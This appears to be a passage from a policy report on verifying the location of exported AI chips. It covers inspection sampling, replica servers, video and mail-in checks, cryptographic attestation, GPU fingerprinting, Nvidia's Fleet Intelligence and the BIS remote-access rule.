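When a tenth of the servers are replicas and a check detects a replica only half the time, the inspector needs 59 checks instead of 29. When *d* is zero, *P* is zero for any *n*, so a better test of each server helps more than a larger sample.

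### Tests that a replica would fail

The simplest of these tests is to switch the server on. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works and examining labels for signs of tampering. The replicas in the indictment did not work, so trying to start one would have exposed it. In a data center, the servers are already running. In a warehouse, the inspector has to ask for a few to be unpacked and connected. An eight-chip server can draw about 10 kilowatts, which is more than an ordinary wall socket supplies. If the buyer cannot power even one of its servers, it has not shown that it can use them.

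A server that starts could still be the wrong one, because an owner might put an older or cheaper machine in the case and copy the serial number onto it. For stronger proof, the inspector can have the chip sign a fresh challenge, as in delay measurement. The inspector should first unplug the server from the network so that a chip in another country cannot answer in its place.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognizing each chip by small differences in its hardware rather than by its signing key, which someone might extract. The method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

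Signed replies take longer to collect than serial numbers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening the chips by serial number and confirming the result with signatures. An inspector might read 299 serial numbers and ask 29 of those chips for a signature. The serial numbers would give a 95% chance of noticing if 1% of the chips were missing. The signatures would give a 95% chance of noticing if replicas had replaced 10% of the chips, but only about a 25% chance if replicas had replaced 1%.

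Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the credentials of everyone they meet against a list of names the company sent beforehand. This would have made it harder for a "Michael" to appear on the day. But a company that is part of the scheme can put a false name on the list, so it is safer to call the law firm at a number the inspector looked up independently.

What the August auditor allegedly did is harder to prevent with a checklist. Inspectors have to take their own photographs, because a host can choose what to show in the pictures it supplies. Sending two inspectors who do not normally work together, or having a second team repeat a few visits, would make it riskier for an inspector to skip an audit.

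The alleged false leases are a reason to visit both the warehouse and the data center named in the lease. AI servers lose value quickly and earn nothing while unused, so a company storing thousands of them should be able to say when and where it will install them.

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections "high" for effectiveness, meaning that even well-resourced evaders would find them difficult to defeat. They based the rating on their own judgment rather than a trial. It is plausible if the inspector tests running chips, but too generous if the inspector only reads labels in a warehouse, because the alleged staging would have cost very little compared with the value of the servers.

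### Notice before the visit and movement after it

Rehman objects to "periodic" audits and wants random or very short-notice visits, so that owners cannot remove incriminating equipment first. An owner with missing chips would instead need to bring them back or find substitutes. Recalling a few servers by air might take a day or two, but recalling thousands, or organizing 100 people to stage replicas, takes longer. Inspections with two days' notice would therefore still defeat many improvised deceptions.

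Short-notice inspections are less useful against an owner who is always prepared. The replicas allegedly staged in August 2025 were still available in December, so a surprise visit that autumn might have found them in place. Inspectors would have had to test the servers to discover that they were replicas.

Surprise visits also have practical problems. An officer who covers several countries has to travel, the host government may expect advance notice, and a data center with strict security may turn away an unexpected visitor or have nobody on duty who can open the racks. A workable compromise is to announce the visit a day or two ahead but keep the choice of chips secret until the inspector is inside. If the company has several sites, it should not know which one the inspector will visit, and simultaneous visits would stop it from moving the same chips between sites.

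Chips can leave the site after a successful inspection, as they reportedly did in the DeepSeek case. If the inspector comes on the same date every year, an owner can send chips away the next day and has almost a year to bring them back. If the inspector instead comes at random, once a year on average and with an equal chance on any day, an owner who sends chips away for 30 days has about an 8% chance of a visit while they are gone. Random visits would therefore catch some absences of this length but miss most of them.

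More frequent visits would help, but BIS does not have the staff. Avellar and Grunewald would instead use delay measurement as a continuous check and send inspectors to high-risk buyers or to places where something looks wrong. According to Tavenner, CSET also sees inspections mainly as a follow-up to delay measurement. The two methods complement each other because an inspector can confirm that a chip with a certain key is in a certain rack, and later timed replies can show that the chip has not gone far.

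### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have long compared countries' records of nuclear material with what they find at facilities, and they too rely on random samples. Chips are easier to inspect in some ways because they come in whole units with serial numbers, whereas uranium may be a powder or a liquid that inspectors have to weigh and analyze, with some error in every measurement.

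Countries accept IAEA inspections by treaty, but BIS has no comparable right to enter a data center in Malaysia. Many countries have also signed an Additional Protocol, a type of agreement introduced in 1997, which lets IAEA inspectors visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for some buildings on a site they are already visiting.

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear facilities that Iraq had declared. They did not discover its secret nuclear weapons program, whose scale became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War. Avellar and Grunewald partly blame the IAEA's reliance on routine inspections of individual facilities. The agency later began to use many kinds of information to assess each country's nuclear capabilities as a whole, and to plan its inspections based on that assessment.

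The sampling formula also covers only declared chips. It gives the chance of noticing that some are missing, but an inspector could find every declared chip at one address while a hidden cluster runs at another. Nuclear inspectors can sometimes find traces of secret work by wiping surfaces and analyzing the dust. Chips leave no such traces, so investigators have to look for other signs, such as unexplained electricity use, customs records or a tip from an employee.

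Export controls have one advantage over the IAEA's position in Iraq. Iraq could build a secret nuclear program without taking anything from its declared stock, but a diverted chip was once a legal product with a serial number, and in most known schemes it had a declared buyer. If complete sales records follow each chip through every resale, an inspector who cannot find a hidden cluster may still discover that chips are missing by visiting their last declared address.

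## Can video calls or posted chips replace a visit?

An inspector who flies to Malaysia to read 29 serial numbers spends far more time traveling than checking chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe three ways to avoid the trip. Fixed cameras can film the racks continuously, the owner's staff can carry a camera through the building while an auditor directs them, or the owner can send a specified chip to a nearby US office at short notice.

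### Cameras that stay in the hall

Nuclear inspectors have long used fixed cameras. The IAEA's Next-Generation Surveillance System keeps them in housings that reveal tampering. In Iraq, the UN Special Commission installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands to confirm that nobody was using the stands for prohibited work. Such cameras extend a visit rather than replace it, because they can show whether anything has changed since the inspectors left.

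An inspector could check a data center's chips in person once, and cameras would then record anyone who removed them. This might have exposed the reported DeepSeek scheme, in which equipment passed inspection and was then sent to China.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend cameras that add the time and place to their footage and hold a digital certificate in their hardware. The certificate lets the auditor confirm which camera recorded the footage, unless someone has extracted that camera's key. It does not prove that the scene in front of the lens is genuine, so each camera should also be in view of at least one other, which would record anyone covering or moving it. A power cut can still stop all the cameras at once, and the auditor then has to decide whether it was an accident.

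Another safeguard comes from a nuclear verification system called Laser Curtain for Containment and Tracking. Laser scanners detect movement across a perimeter around the guarded items, while cameras film the area. An evader would have to fake both the laser readings and the video, and make them agree. This is much harder than faking video alone only if the scanners also sign their data. If both streams pass unsigned through a computer the owner controls, the owner can alter them together.

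Data halls are harder to monitor than stores of nuclear material because people work in them. Technicians open racks to replace cables, drives and failed chips, and on camera a repair can look much like a theft. Someone has to check each event against maintenance records that the owner writes.

Suitable cameras may also be hard to buy, because those built to IAEA standards are not on general sale. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a commercial model from Axis that has a security chip and digital certificates, but they could not confirm that it adds the time or place to its footage.

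### A tour with an auditor on the line

In a directed walkthrough, staff film the outside of the building, the server rooms, the rack labels and the serial numbers. The auditor chooses the route, asks them to open particular racks and has them hold up a code the auditor has just given them. The auditor then compares the racks and serial numbers with the export records and the site's floor plan. A walkthrough needs no installation, so it suits sites where fixed cameras are not feasible and cases where another check has raised suspicion.

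The code shows that the owner is not playing an old recording. Choosing the racks during the call is meant to stop the owner from preparing only a few of them. Staff also supply screenshots from the server management software, but these are weak evidence of location because such software can list machines in any country.

In Avellar and Grunewald's plan, the company provides the camera for the walkthrough, and BIS only approves the specifications. Encrypting the video protects it from outsiders, but the owner is at one end of the connection and can interfere before the encryption starts. A sealed camera that BIS lends to the site would be safer.

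### Generated video in 2026

Avellar and Grunewald consider real-time deepfakes a significant threat to video inspections, though they do not cite a case of anyone deceiving an inspector with one. In early 2024, fraudsters tricked an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong into paying out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes. Police believed the fraudsters had prepared the footage beforehand, so an unexpected request might have exposed them.

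Newer systems can respond to unexpected requests. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generated scenes that a user could move through in real time, at 24 frames per second, and kept them consistent for a few minutes. It often produced illegible text unless the text was in its starting description. This would only partly hinder a faked tour, because the owner knows most of the labels in advance. Genie 3 is also 16 months old, so an auditor should not assume that current systems share its weaknesses.

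The safeguards differ in how well they hold up against generated video and against genuine video of a staged scene:

| Safeguard | Against generated video | Against a staged scene |
|---|---|---|
| Signed footage | Strong while the camera's key is secret | None |
| Cameras in view of each other | Moderate: the fake views must agree | Weak if the staging came first |
| Unpredictable instructions | Moderate, and weaker as models improve | Moderate: every rack must look right |
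| Laser perimeter | Strong if the scanners sign their data | Weak if the staging came first |

An auditor can give more demanding instructions during a video call. Asking staff to return to the same rack after 40 minutes tests whether the scratches and cables are still the same, and asking them to pull out a server and remove a part tests whether the objects behave like real ones. Better video-generation models will pass more of these tests, but they won't help anyone forge the signature on signed footage.

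A smuggler may not need AI-generated video to fool an auditor. In the Super Micro case, the auditors allegedly received real photos and videos of replica servers. A live video tour of the same warehouses would have shown the same replicas, and staff could have held up any code the auditor chose. To detect the replicas, the auditor would have needed to ask staff to open a server or switch one on.

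### Which building is on the screen?

An auditor cannot tell which building the servers are in, even from a live, unaltered video of working servers, because one data hall looks much like another. An owner with halls in Malaysia and China could give the tour in China and claim it was in Malaysia.

The time that staff take to respond does not help locate the camera. If they need two seconds to hold up the code, the formula for delay measurement puts the camera within 200,000 km at fiber speed, which includes everywhere on Earth. The location data in the footage is not much better. If it comes from a satellite receiver in the camera, it has the same weaknesses as any other satellite fix.

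A video call gives better evidence if it is one unbroken shot that starts in the street. The auditor can compare the road, the neighboring buildings and the roof with satellite images, check the weather, and then follow the camera to the racks. The shot must continue through the security gate, because a tour that stops there could resume in another building. Some operators will object to filming the gate and the route past it.

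A fixed camera could also reply to timed challenges from a landmark server, using the key that signs its footage. This adds little for chips in use, which can reply themselves, but it would be more useful in a warehouse, where the chips have no power. The timed replies would limit how far the camera could be from the server, and the signed footage would show whether the boxes had moved. An inspector would still have to check what was in the boxes.

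### A parcel with a deadline

A return request avoids most of the problems with pictures, because the verifier receives the chip itself. BIS or an auditor picks serial numbers at random and tells the owners to send those chips to a US embassy, a consulate or an office of the US Commercial Service. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours. BIS examines each chip and sends it back. If a chip is late or missing, or shows signs of tampering, BIS investigates further or inspects the site.

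BIS wants to know where a chip was when the request went out, and its arrival at the embassy in Kuala Lumpur proves only that it is in Malaysia now. But if the deadline is too short for a chip to arrive from China, one that arrives on time was not in China when the request went out.

This resembles delay measurement with a parcel instead of a signal, but the limit on speed is much less reliable. An airliner flying at 900 km/h covers 21,600 km in 24 hours, enough to reach any place on Earth. The deadline therefore depends on how long it takes to pack a chip, book a shipment and clear customs. Here are some assumed times for a chip in the Malaysian state of Johor and one in Shenzhen, both sent to Kuala Lumpur by an express carrier:

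| Stage | From Johor | From Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Remove and pack the chip | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Wait for the carrier | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Transport to Kuala Lumpur | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Customs in both countries | None | 12 hours |
| Final delivery | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| **Total** | **16 hours** | **34 hours** |

With these times, only one of the two chips would meet a 24-hour deadline, but both would meet a 48-hour one, so the upper end of Avellar and Grunewald's range may be too long for Malaysia. Even 24 hours could be too long if the owner sends someone with the chip on a passenger flight, which takes about four hours. The plane ticket and a day of that person's work would cost very little compared with the chip.

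Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established carrier such as FedEx, DHL or UPS, which makes it harder to send the chip from an unauthorized place. The carrier's record of where and when it collected the parcel may be better evidence than the delivery time. In the example, the carrier collects the chip in Johor eight hours after the request. If BIS required collection at the declared address within 12 hours, the owner of a chip in Shenzhen would have that long to remove it from its server and get it across a border to Johor.

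Shorter deadlines also make more honest owners late. A request may arrive on a public holiday, or the site may be on an island with one flight a day. Near a forbidden country, there may be no workable deadline. Hanoi is less than 200 km by road from the Chinese border, so a truck could bring a chip from southern China in about the time an honest owner needs to send one from the other end of Vietnam.

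### What the receiving office needs

Meeting the deadline doesn't show where a chip is if the owner can send a different one. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner might move a serial-number label to another chip or send a replica. They want staff who can identify chips and spot such substitutions. The offices would also need secure storage and standard procedures for receiving chips.

Checking only the label would leave open the weakness that the Super Micro defendants allegedly exploited. The office could instead connect the chip to a test machine and have the chip sign a fresh challenge. This is easier to do at the office than in a suspect's warehouse, because BIS controls the power, the network and the test machine. But each office would need a machine for every type of chip it might receive.

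Staffing could be difficult too. The Commercial Service is part of the International Trade Administration, and Congress's auditors had concerns about that agency's staff who checked firearms exports for BIS. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

BIS also needs a central registry of serial numbers and owners to know which chip to request from whom. Even if Congress made the Chip Security Act's optional registry mandatory, it might miss resales between foreign companies, because recording them depends on the resellers and often on their governments. If the registry were out of date, BIS would send its request to a company that had already sold the chip. That company may have a good explanation, and BIS would at least learn that the record is wrong.

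### How much trouble is one chip?

Avellar and Grunewald argue that return requests would be a small burden because data centers already replace chips that fail. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% of the GPUs a year, or about five. BIS could also lend owners replacements from a reserve stock while it examined their chips.

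Whether requests would add only a small fraction to this number depends on how many BIS sends to each site. At a site with 2,000 chips, one or two requests a year would add little, but two requests have only a 19% chance of revealing that a tenth of the chips are missing. Raising that chance to 95% takes 29 requests, more than three times the normal number of replacements. Requests could add a smaller share across a large group of sites. Owners of a million chips would replace about 4,500 a year at the same rate, so 299 requests would add less than 7%. If 1% of all the chips were missing, those requests would have a 95% chance of revealing a problem somewhere in the group, but not a 95% chance of revealing it at any particular site.

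A failed chip is also easier to give up than a working one, because it has already stopped earning money and technicians can usually choose when to replace it. A return request, by contrast, has to be met within a day or two and may interrupt a job that is using the chip.

Newer hardware makes removal harder. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack in which 72 GPUs work together almost as one machine. The GPUs sit in 18 trays of four. Each circuit board carries two GPUs and a processor, so the owner cannot unplug a single GPU and send it. The practical choice is to send a whole tray, which takes four GPUs out of service and interrupts any job that uses all 72. The tray may also contain drives with customers' data, which the owner would want to remove first. BIS would need spare trays rather than spare chips, and the office would need a way to power and cool them.

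Boxed servers in a warehouse are not running any jobs, but a server with eight chips can weigh more than 100 kg. Someone has to open it to remove the chips or ship the whole machine.

### Two verdicts on posted chips

Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video inspection "medium" and return requests "high". According to Tavenner, CSET concluded that neither video nor mail-in inspections are secure enough.

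The two assessments of video calls differ less than they appear to. A sophisticated evader could defeat a "medium" method, which is also a reason to call it insecure. The disagreement is over whether to use it anyway. CSET wants BIS to accept a method from companies only if it meets all four criteria, whereas Avellar and Grunewald would combine imperfect methods so that an evader has to defeat several.

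The sources disagree about whether posted chips can replace a visit. Rating return requests as highly as on-site inspections makes sense only if a chip that has the right identity and arrives on time must have been in the country when BIS asked for it. That isn't true if the office accepts a substitute or the owner can fly the real chip in from abroad. If either is likely, CSET's verdict is reasonable.

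CSET asked which methods qualify now, when no office is equipped to receive and test the chips, whereas Avellar and Grunewald considered what BIS could set up in about a year, including the registry and trained staff. Their rating is plausible for a program that tests each chip's key and requires the carrier to collect the chip within hours. With a 48-hour deadline and a label check, "medium" would be more accurate, because a state-linked buyer could easily afford the flight or a convincing substitute.

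CSET recommends combining delay measurement with a few physical inspections, and its plan doesn't include video calls or posted chips. But these cheaper checks can help BIS choose where to send its officers. An owner who refuses to open a rack on camera, or cannot produce a chip it supposedly has in storage, is a good candidate for a visit.

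## What does a data center's attestation prove?

Inspections, video calls and return requests all show an outsider at least a few chips. A regulator could save that effort by relying on an "attestation", a word used for two very different kinds of statement. In an operator attestation, a data center or its auditor declares which chips the data center holds and where, though the operator may be lying. In a cryptographic attestation, a chip signs a message with a secret key built into it. This signature is very hard to fake, but it contains no information about the chip's location.

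### What operators sign

| Document | What it asserts | Who can check it | What a false one puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-user statement | Who will use the chips, and for what | The exporter, an auditor or BIS | Fines, prosecution and future supply |
| Inventory log | Which chips a site has received and still holds | Anyone who can compare it with the racks | The same, if BIS relies on the log |
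| Half-yearly report by an approved data center | That the site is keeping to its terms | BIS | The site's approval, as well as fines |
| Audit report | That an outside firm found the records or chips in order | The exporter or BIS | The auditor's reputation |

The buyer signs the end-user statement before export, so it is a promise and cannot show where the chips are later. Avellar and Grunewald propose comparing it with the license, the invoice, the purchase order and the buyer's line of business. For example, an order for 5,000 drug-research chips would look suspicious if it came from a property developer. But a smuggler can register a company whose stated business fits the order, and Avellar and Grunewald rate the line-of-business check "low" for effectiveness.

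An inventory log lists the chips a data center has now, but only foreign data centers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has approved in advance have to keep one. BIS created this status, called Data Center Validated End User, in 2024 to make exports to such sites quicker and more reliable, according to its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. Operators write their own half-yearly reports, and chips could be gone for almost six months between two reports.

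Avellar and Grunewald also propose picking chips at random and tracing each one through the paperwork, from the manufacturer to the final data center. Certification schemes for sustainable commodities already trace goods this way. The method is stronger than a single statement because several companies produce the documents. A buyer can falsify its own intake records, but they have to match the carrier's tracking data.

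A smuggler can still forge documents or secretly own several of the companies. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method "low" as well. They would limit it to direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries, because the network of resellers is too large to trace. BIS already has legal authority to review these documents, but it is unclear how systematically it does so.

### What a lie costs

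The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids making false statements to BIS, directly or through someone else. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction without going through a criminal court.

Lying can still be profitable despite these penalties. Suppose that diverting $10 million worth of servers brings an extra profit of $3 million, and that the owner has a one-in-ten chance of paying the maximum civil fine of $20 million. The expected fine is $2 million, which leaves an expected profit of $1 million. An established cloud company would also risk losing its chip supply, which could cost it far more than the fine. A shell company that plans to disappear may never even pay the fine.

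The exporter also takes a risk if it accepts a statement that looks false. BIS guidance lists "red flags", such as an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs, and the exporter must ask about any it notices. It is not allowed to protect itself by staying ignorant, for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips.

An outside audit adds a second signature to the operator's attestation. This helps most when the auditor has more to lose than its client does, which was hardly true of the "friendly" auditor that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. BIS could give auditors more to lose by accrediting them and withdrawing accreditation from those who sign false reports. The report's value as evidence of location also depends on what the auditor checked. Comparing the operator's records with each other only shows whether they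 agree. To learn where the chips are, the auditor has to visit them, which makes the audit a physical inspection.

### How a chip proves its identity

Cryptographic attestation relies on pairs of keys. A secret key makes signatures, and the matching public key can check them but cannot make new ones. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key. It also signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
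2. The verifier sends the chip a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip combines the challenge with measurements of its software and signs the result. A measurement is a short number computed from a piece of software, and it changes if anyone alters that software.
4. The verifier checks the certificate with the manufacturer's public key and the signature with the chip's. It then compares the challenge with the one it sent, and the measurements with those of approved software.

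Each part blocks a different fraud. Without the certificate, an owner could generate a key pair on a laptop and claim it belonged to a chip. Without a fresh challenge, the owner could record one valid reply and resend it for years. The measurements show whether someone has replaced the chip's software with a version that gives false reports.

Real systems often add more links to the chain. Intel's server processors, for example, sign their reports with a key generated by a protected program on the processor, rather than directly with a factory key. Another protected program certifies that signing key with a key derived from that particular processor, and Intel issues a certificate for the derived key. The verifier follows the certificates back to Intel.

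The signed reply can be written as

*reply* = Sign(*k*, *c*, *m*)

where *k* is the chip's secret key, *c* is the challenge and *m* is the set of software measurements. None of these changes when someone moves the chip from Johor to Shenzhen, so the verifier receives an equally valid reply from either city. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, make the same point about the confidential-computing features of Intel and AMD processors. Those attestations prove "what code is running" but not "where it is running". Delay measurement adds some information about place by timing the reply.

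### A register of chips and sites

A chip's proof of identity can also become evidence of its location if someone trustworthy has seen the chip at a site. For example, an inspector at a site in Johor can have a chip sign a challenge on the spot to prove which chip it is, then record its public key with the site, date and rack. Anyone who uses that record as evidence of the chip's location has to trust the inspector.

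A site registry is a collection of such records. A registry of public keys is harder to spoof than one of serial numbers, but its quality depends on who made the entries. If operators register their own chips without a witness, the chips' identities have cryptographic backing, but their locations are still only operator attestations.

Each record is correct only until the chip moves. If the chip in Johor signs another challenge a year later, the verifier learns that the chip still works, but not whether it is still in Johor. Suppose that 5% of registered chips change site each year and nobody updates their records. After four years, about 81% of the records (0.95⁴) would still be correct. The verifier could not tell which 19% were wrong, because every chip could still sign a valid reply.

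Honest owners also move chips when they sell old servers or close a site, so the registry needs a rule for reporting moves to keep those owners' records current. To catch an owner who breaks the rule, the verifier needs another visit, a timed reply or some link between the chip and the building.

### Proof of Cloud

Rezabek and colleagues try to create such a link for confidential virtual machines. These are rented virtual computers whose memory the processor encrypts, so whoever runs the host machine cannot read it. If an online bank runs its service on one, its customers can check which code is running, but not whether the machine is in a guarded data center or in a back room where someone could attack the hardware.

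The Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) design adds a second signature to the processor's own. It comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the server that has its own key and records which software has started. The data center provider issues the certificate for the TPM's key because it knows which servers are in its buildings. Like a registry entry, the certificate links the key to a server in one of those buildings.

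The verifier then has to confirm that the processor and the TPM are in the same machine:

1. The verifier sends a fresh challenge to the virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine obtains a signed report from the processor, including measurements of the software that started inside it.
3. It obtains a second signed report on the same start-up from a virtual TPM, a software version that the host runs for each virtual machine.
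4. The verifier checks both signatures and compares the measurements, which have to agree.

The comparison is meant to detect what Rezabek and colleagues call a "mix-and-match" attack, in which an operator runs the virtual machine on hardware it controls but forwards the TPM requests to an honest server in the cloud. Both signatures are genuine, but they come from different machines. In a crude version of the attack, the two sets of measurements differ, which exposes the attack.

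A more careful operator would try to make the measurements agree. The risk is greatest when a customer rents a whole physical server and installs the host software, because the customer then controls everything beneath the virtual machine. Here, DCEA ties the virtual TPM's key to the physical TPM's record of the host software, so the key works only if the expected software has started. The virtual machine also includes a fingerprint of that key in the processor's signed report, which links the virtual machine to the host software and the physical TPM.

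Rezabek and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, DCEA resists relay attacks even when the host software is hostile. They built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel processors. AMD's equivalent system measures software only at launch, so it cannot yet supply everything needed for DCEA's comparison. If the provider runs the host software and the virtual TPM itself, the guarantee depends more on the provider's honesty.

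DCEA would need changes before BIS could use it on AI chips. It links a data center to a processor and its virtual machine but not to the GPUs in the same server, so it would need a secure link to each GPU. The provider's certificate would also have to name a particular site. A certificate showing only that a server belongs to a company with data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere would not show which country the server is in.

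The harder problem is that DCEA trusts the owner of the building. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. That is reasonable for Google, but a verifier looking for diversion may suspect the owner. DCEA also assumes that someone erases the sensitive keys when a server leaves the protected site. If an owner shipped a complete server to China with its keys intact, the processor and the TPM would stay together, so both signatures would still be valid and the measurements would still agree.

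### When someone copies the key

All of these checks assume that only one chip holds each secret key. Confidential computing protects well against hostile software, but much less well against someone who can open the server. Rezabek and colleagues cite recent attacks that used physical access to extract attestation keys from Intel processors, and say such attacks cost less than $1,000. Intel and AMD both exclude these physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to withstand.

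Nvidia's GPUs may have a similar weakness. Nvidia did not design their confidential-computing features to resist advanced physical attacks, and Tee and Happel argue that specialized laboratory equipment could extract the keys. They cite no case of anyone doing this to an Nvidia GPU, but a diverter would have unlimited physical access and a strong financial motive.

If the owner of a GPU in China copied its key to a small computer in Malaysia, that computer could pass both the registry check and delay measurement in the GPU's place. Every chip has a different key, so the owner would have to repeat the extraction for each one. Even if each extraction took a technician a full day, the labor would cost little compared with a GPU that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

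If responses signed with the same key come from two distant places at once, the verifier knows that someone has copied the key. The manufacturer can then revoke the certificate. But the owner can avoid detection by never letting the diverted GPU respond.

### Recognizing a GPU by its hardware

Tee and Happel counter key theft by using the small manufacturing variations in every GPU, which nobody can copy as a file. Their test turns these variations into a fingerprint by making the GPU's processing units race each other.

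Each unit tries to add one to a shared counter and records the value it finds, which shows its place in the order. The units repeat this race many times, and the ones that tend to get there early differ from one GPU to another. Tee and Happel refined the test by trial and error, because Nvidia does not publish enough about how its chips work to predict the results.

A single fingerprint would be no better than a password, since the owner could record it and send it again. The verifier therefore includes a number called a seed, which changes the delays before each race and the part of each unit that takes part. A different seed produces a different fingerprint from the same GPU. Before a GPU is sold, the manufacturer runs the test with many seeds and stores the results. Later, the verifier sends one of these seeds and compares the reply with the stored fingerprints by adding up the differences:

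*d*(*a*, *b*) = |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|

Here *a* and *b* are two fingerprints, each a list of *n* counter values. The stored fingerprint with the smallest *d* is the match.

Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, running each of two seeds ten times per GPU, for 480 runs in all. They stored eight of every ten runs as fingerprints and used the other two as tests. A single test run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5%). When they made two test runs and kept the better match, accuracy was 100% (interval 98.5 to 100%).

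The sample is very small for a method that would have to cover hundreds of thousands of chips. Twenty-four GPUs form 276 pairs that the test could confuse, whereas a million GPUs form about 500 billion. An evader with 1,000 permitted GPUs could also test them all and use the most similar one in place of a diverted GPU. Tee and Happel expect that larger numbers would require more fingerprints per chip. They have not yet shown that a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, aging and temperature changes.

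Recording enough fingerprints looks manageable. A weekly check for five years would use up 260 seeds. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so eight runs per seed would take about 100 minutes per GPU before sale.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. To bound the distance, the verifier has to subtract the time the GPU spent on the test. If the owner found a way to run the test 1% faster, perhaps by raising the GPU's clock speed, the 29 milliseconds saved could hide an extra 2,900 km of fiber between the GPU and the landmark server. To keep the added error below 100 km, the verifier would have to know the fastest possible run time to within a millisecond, or about one part in 2,900.

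The verifier cannot avoid this by using the key for a timed check and the fingerprint for a separate, untimed one. An owner with a copied key could pass both checks by leaving a small computer in Malaysia to answer the timed challenges while the real GPU calculates its fingerprints in China and sends them over the internet.

The fingerprint must also be impossible to simulate quickly. Tee and Happel acknowledge that establishing this would take repeated attempts to break the test, ideally by people with inside knowledge of the chip. They suggest developing many tests and keeping some in reserve, so that an evader who had defeated every known test might still face a new one. But the manufacturer would have to run the reserve tests on every GPU before selling it, because otherwise the verifier would have no stored results for comparison.

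### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Operators already use software to track large numbers of GPUs, and Nvidia now wants to use such software against diversion. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) based outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. It gave no start date. Fleet Intelligence has been available since 2025 and covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Nvidia says customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits.

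The tool is free and open-source. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, lists the functions that Nvidia advertised in May: a view of a company's GPUs around the world, monitoring of their health, and cryptographic checks of their integrity. These functions rest on different kinds of evidence, and so does the location check that Nvidia has been developing:

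| Function | Source of the information | How an owner could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet view and health monitoring | Telemetry, meaning readings that software collects from the servers | By altering the software or the readings |
| Integrity check | A signed reply from the GPU | By copying the GPU's key |
| Location check under development | The delay of replies to Nvidia's servers | By copying the key or compromising a server |

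Telemetry helps an honest operator find a GPU that is failing or has stopped reporting. It is weak evidence against a dishonest operator, who controls the computers that collect it. CSET found that similar inventory tools are not secure enough to verify location. Publishing the code lets customers confirm that the software does not spy on them, but it does not ensure that every customer runs an unaltered copy.

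According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia's delay-based check would reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. The November announcement does not explain how Fleet Intelligence determines location, or how many of the 100,000 GPUs use delay measurement. A BIS auditor who sees a GPU on the tool's map should therefore ask how the tool determined its location. If the location came from the operator's own settings, the map is only a more convenient form of operator attestation.

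Some owners will also be more willing to comply with the requirement than others. A neocloud that wants more GPUs next year has a reason to install the tool. One reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that it would gladly install the tool if that helped get approval. A smuggling ring has no such reason once the GPUs have arrived.

A further question is whether to trust Nvidia, which sells the GPUs, supplies the tool and runs the servers that measure the delay. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes Nvidia's wider compliance program as a departure from its past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia will also continue its own checks at customers' sites.

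### The remote-access rule

A perfect record of where all GPUs are does not show who uses them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took up that problem in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that came into force on 19 November 2026. BIS had stated in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet did not count as an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that a Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy.

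Under the new rule, a data center needs a license if it provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Computing power for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, is exempt.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers.

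An operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work between linked data centers, which share resources and balance their workloads over a network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide for the law firm's clients, explains that BIS adds up the computing power of linked sites. An operator that provided Chinese companies with 400 H100s at each of two linked sites would need a license.

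The rule requires data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership by people in the listed countries. It also amends the recordkeeping part of the export regulations. To show compliance, an operator needs records of where each customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, how much computing power these customers can use, and which of the operator's sites are linked. A list of serial numbers and racks would not contain this information.

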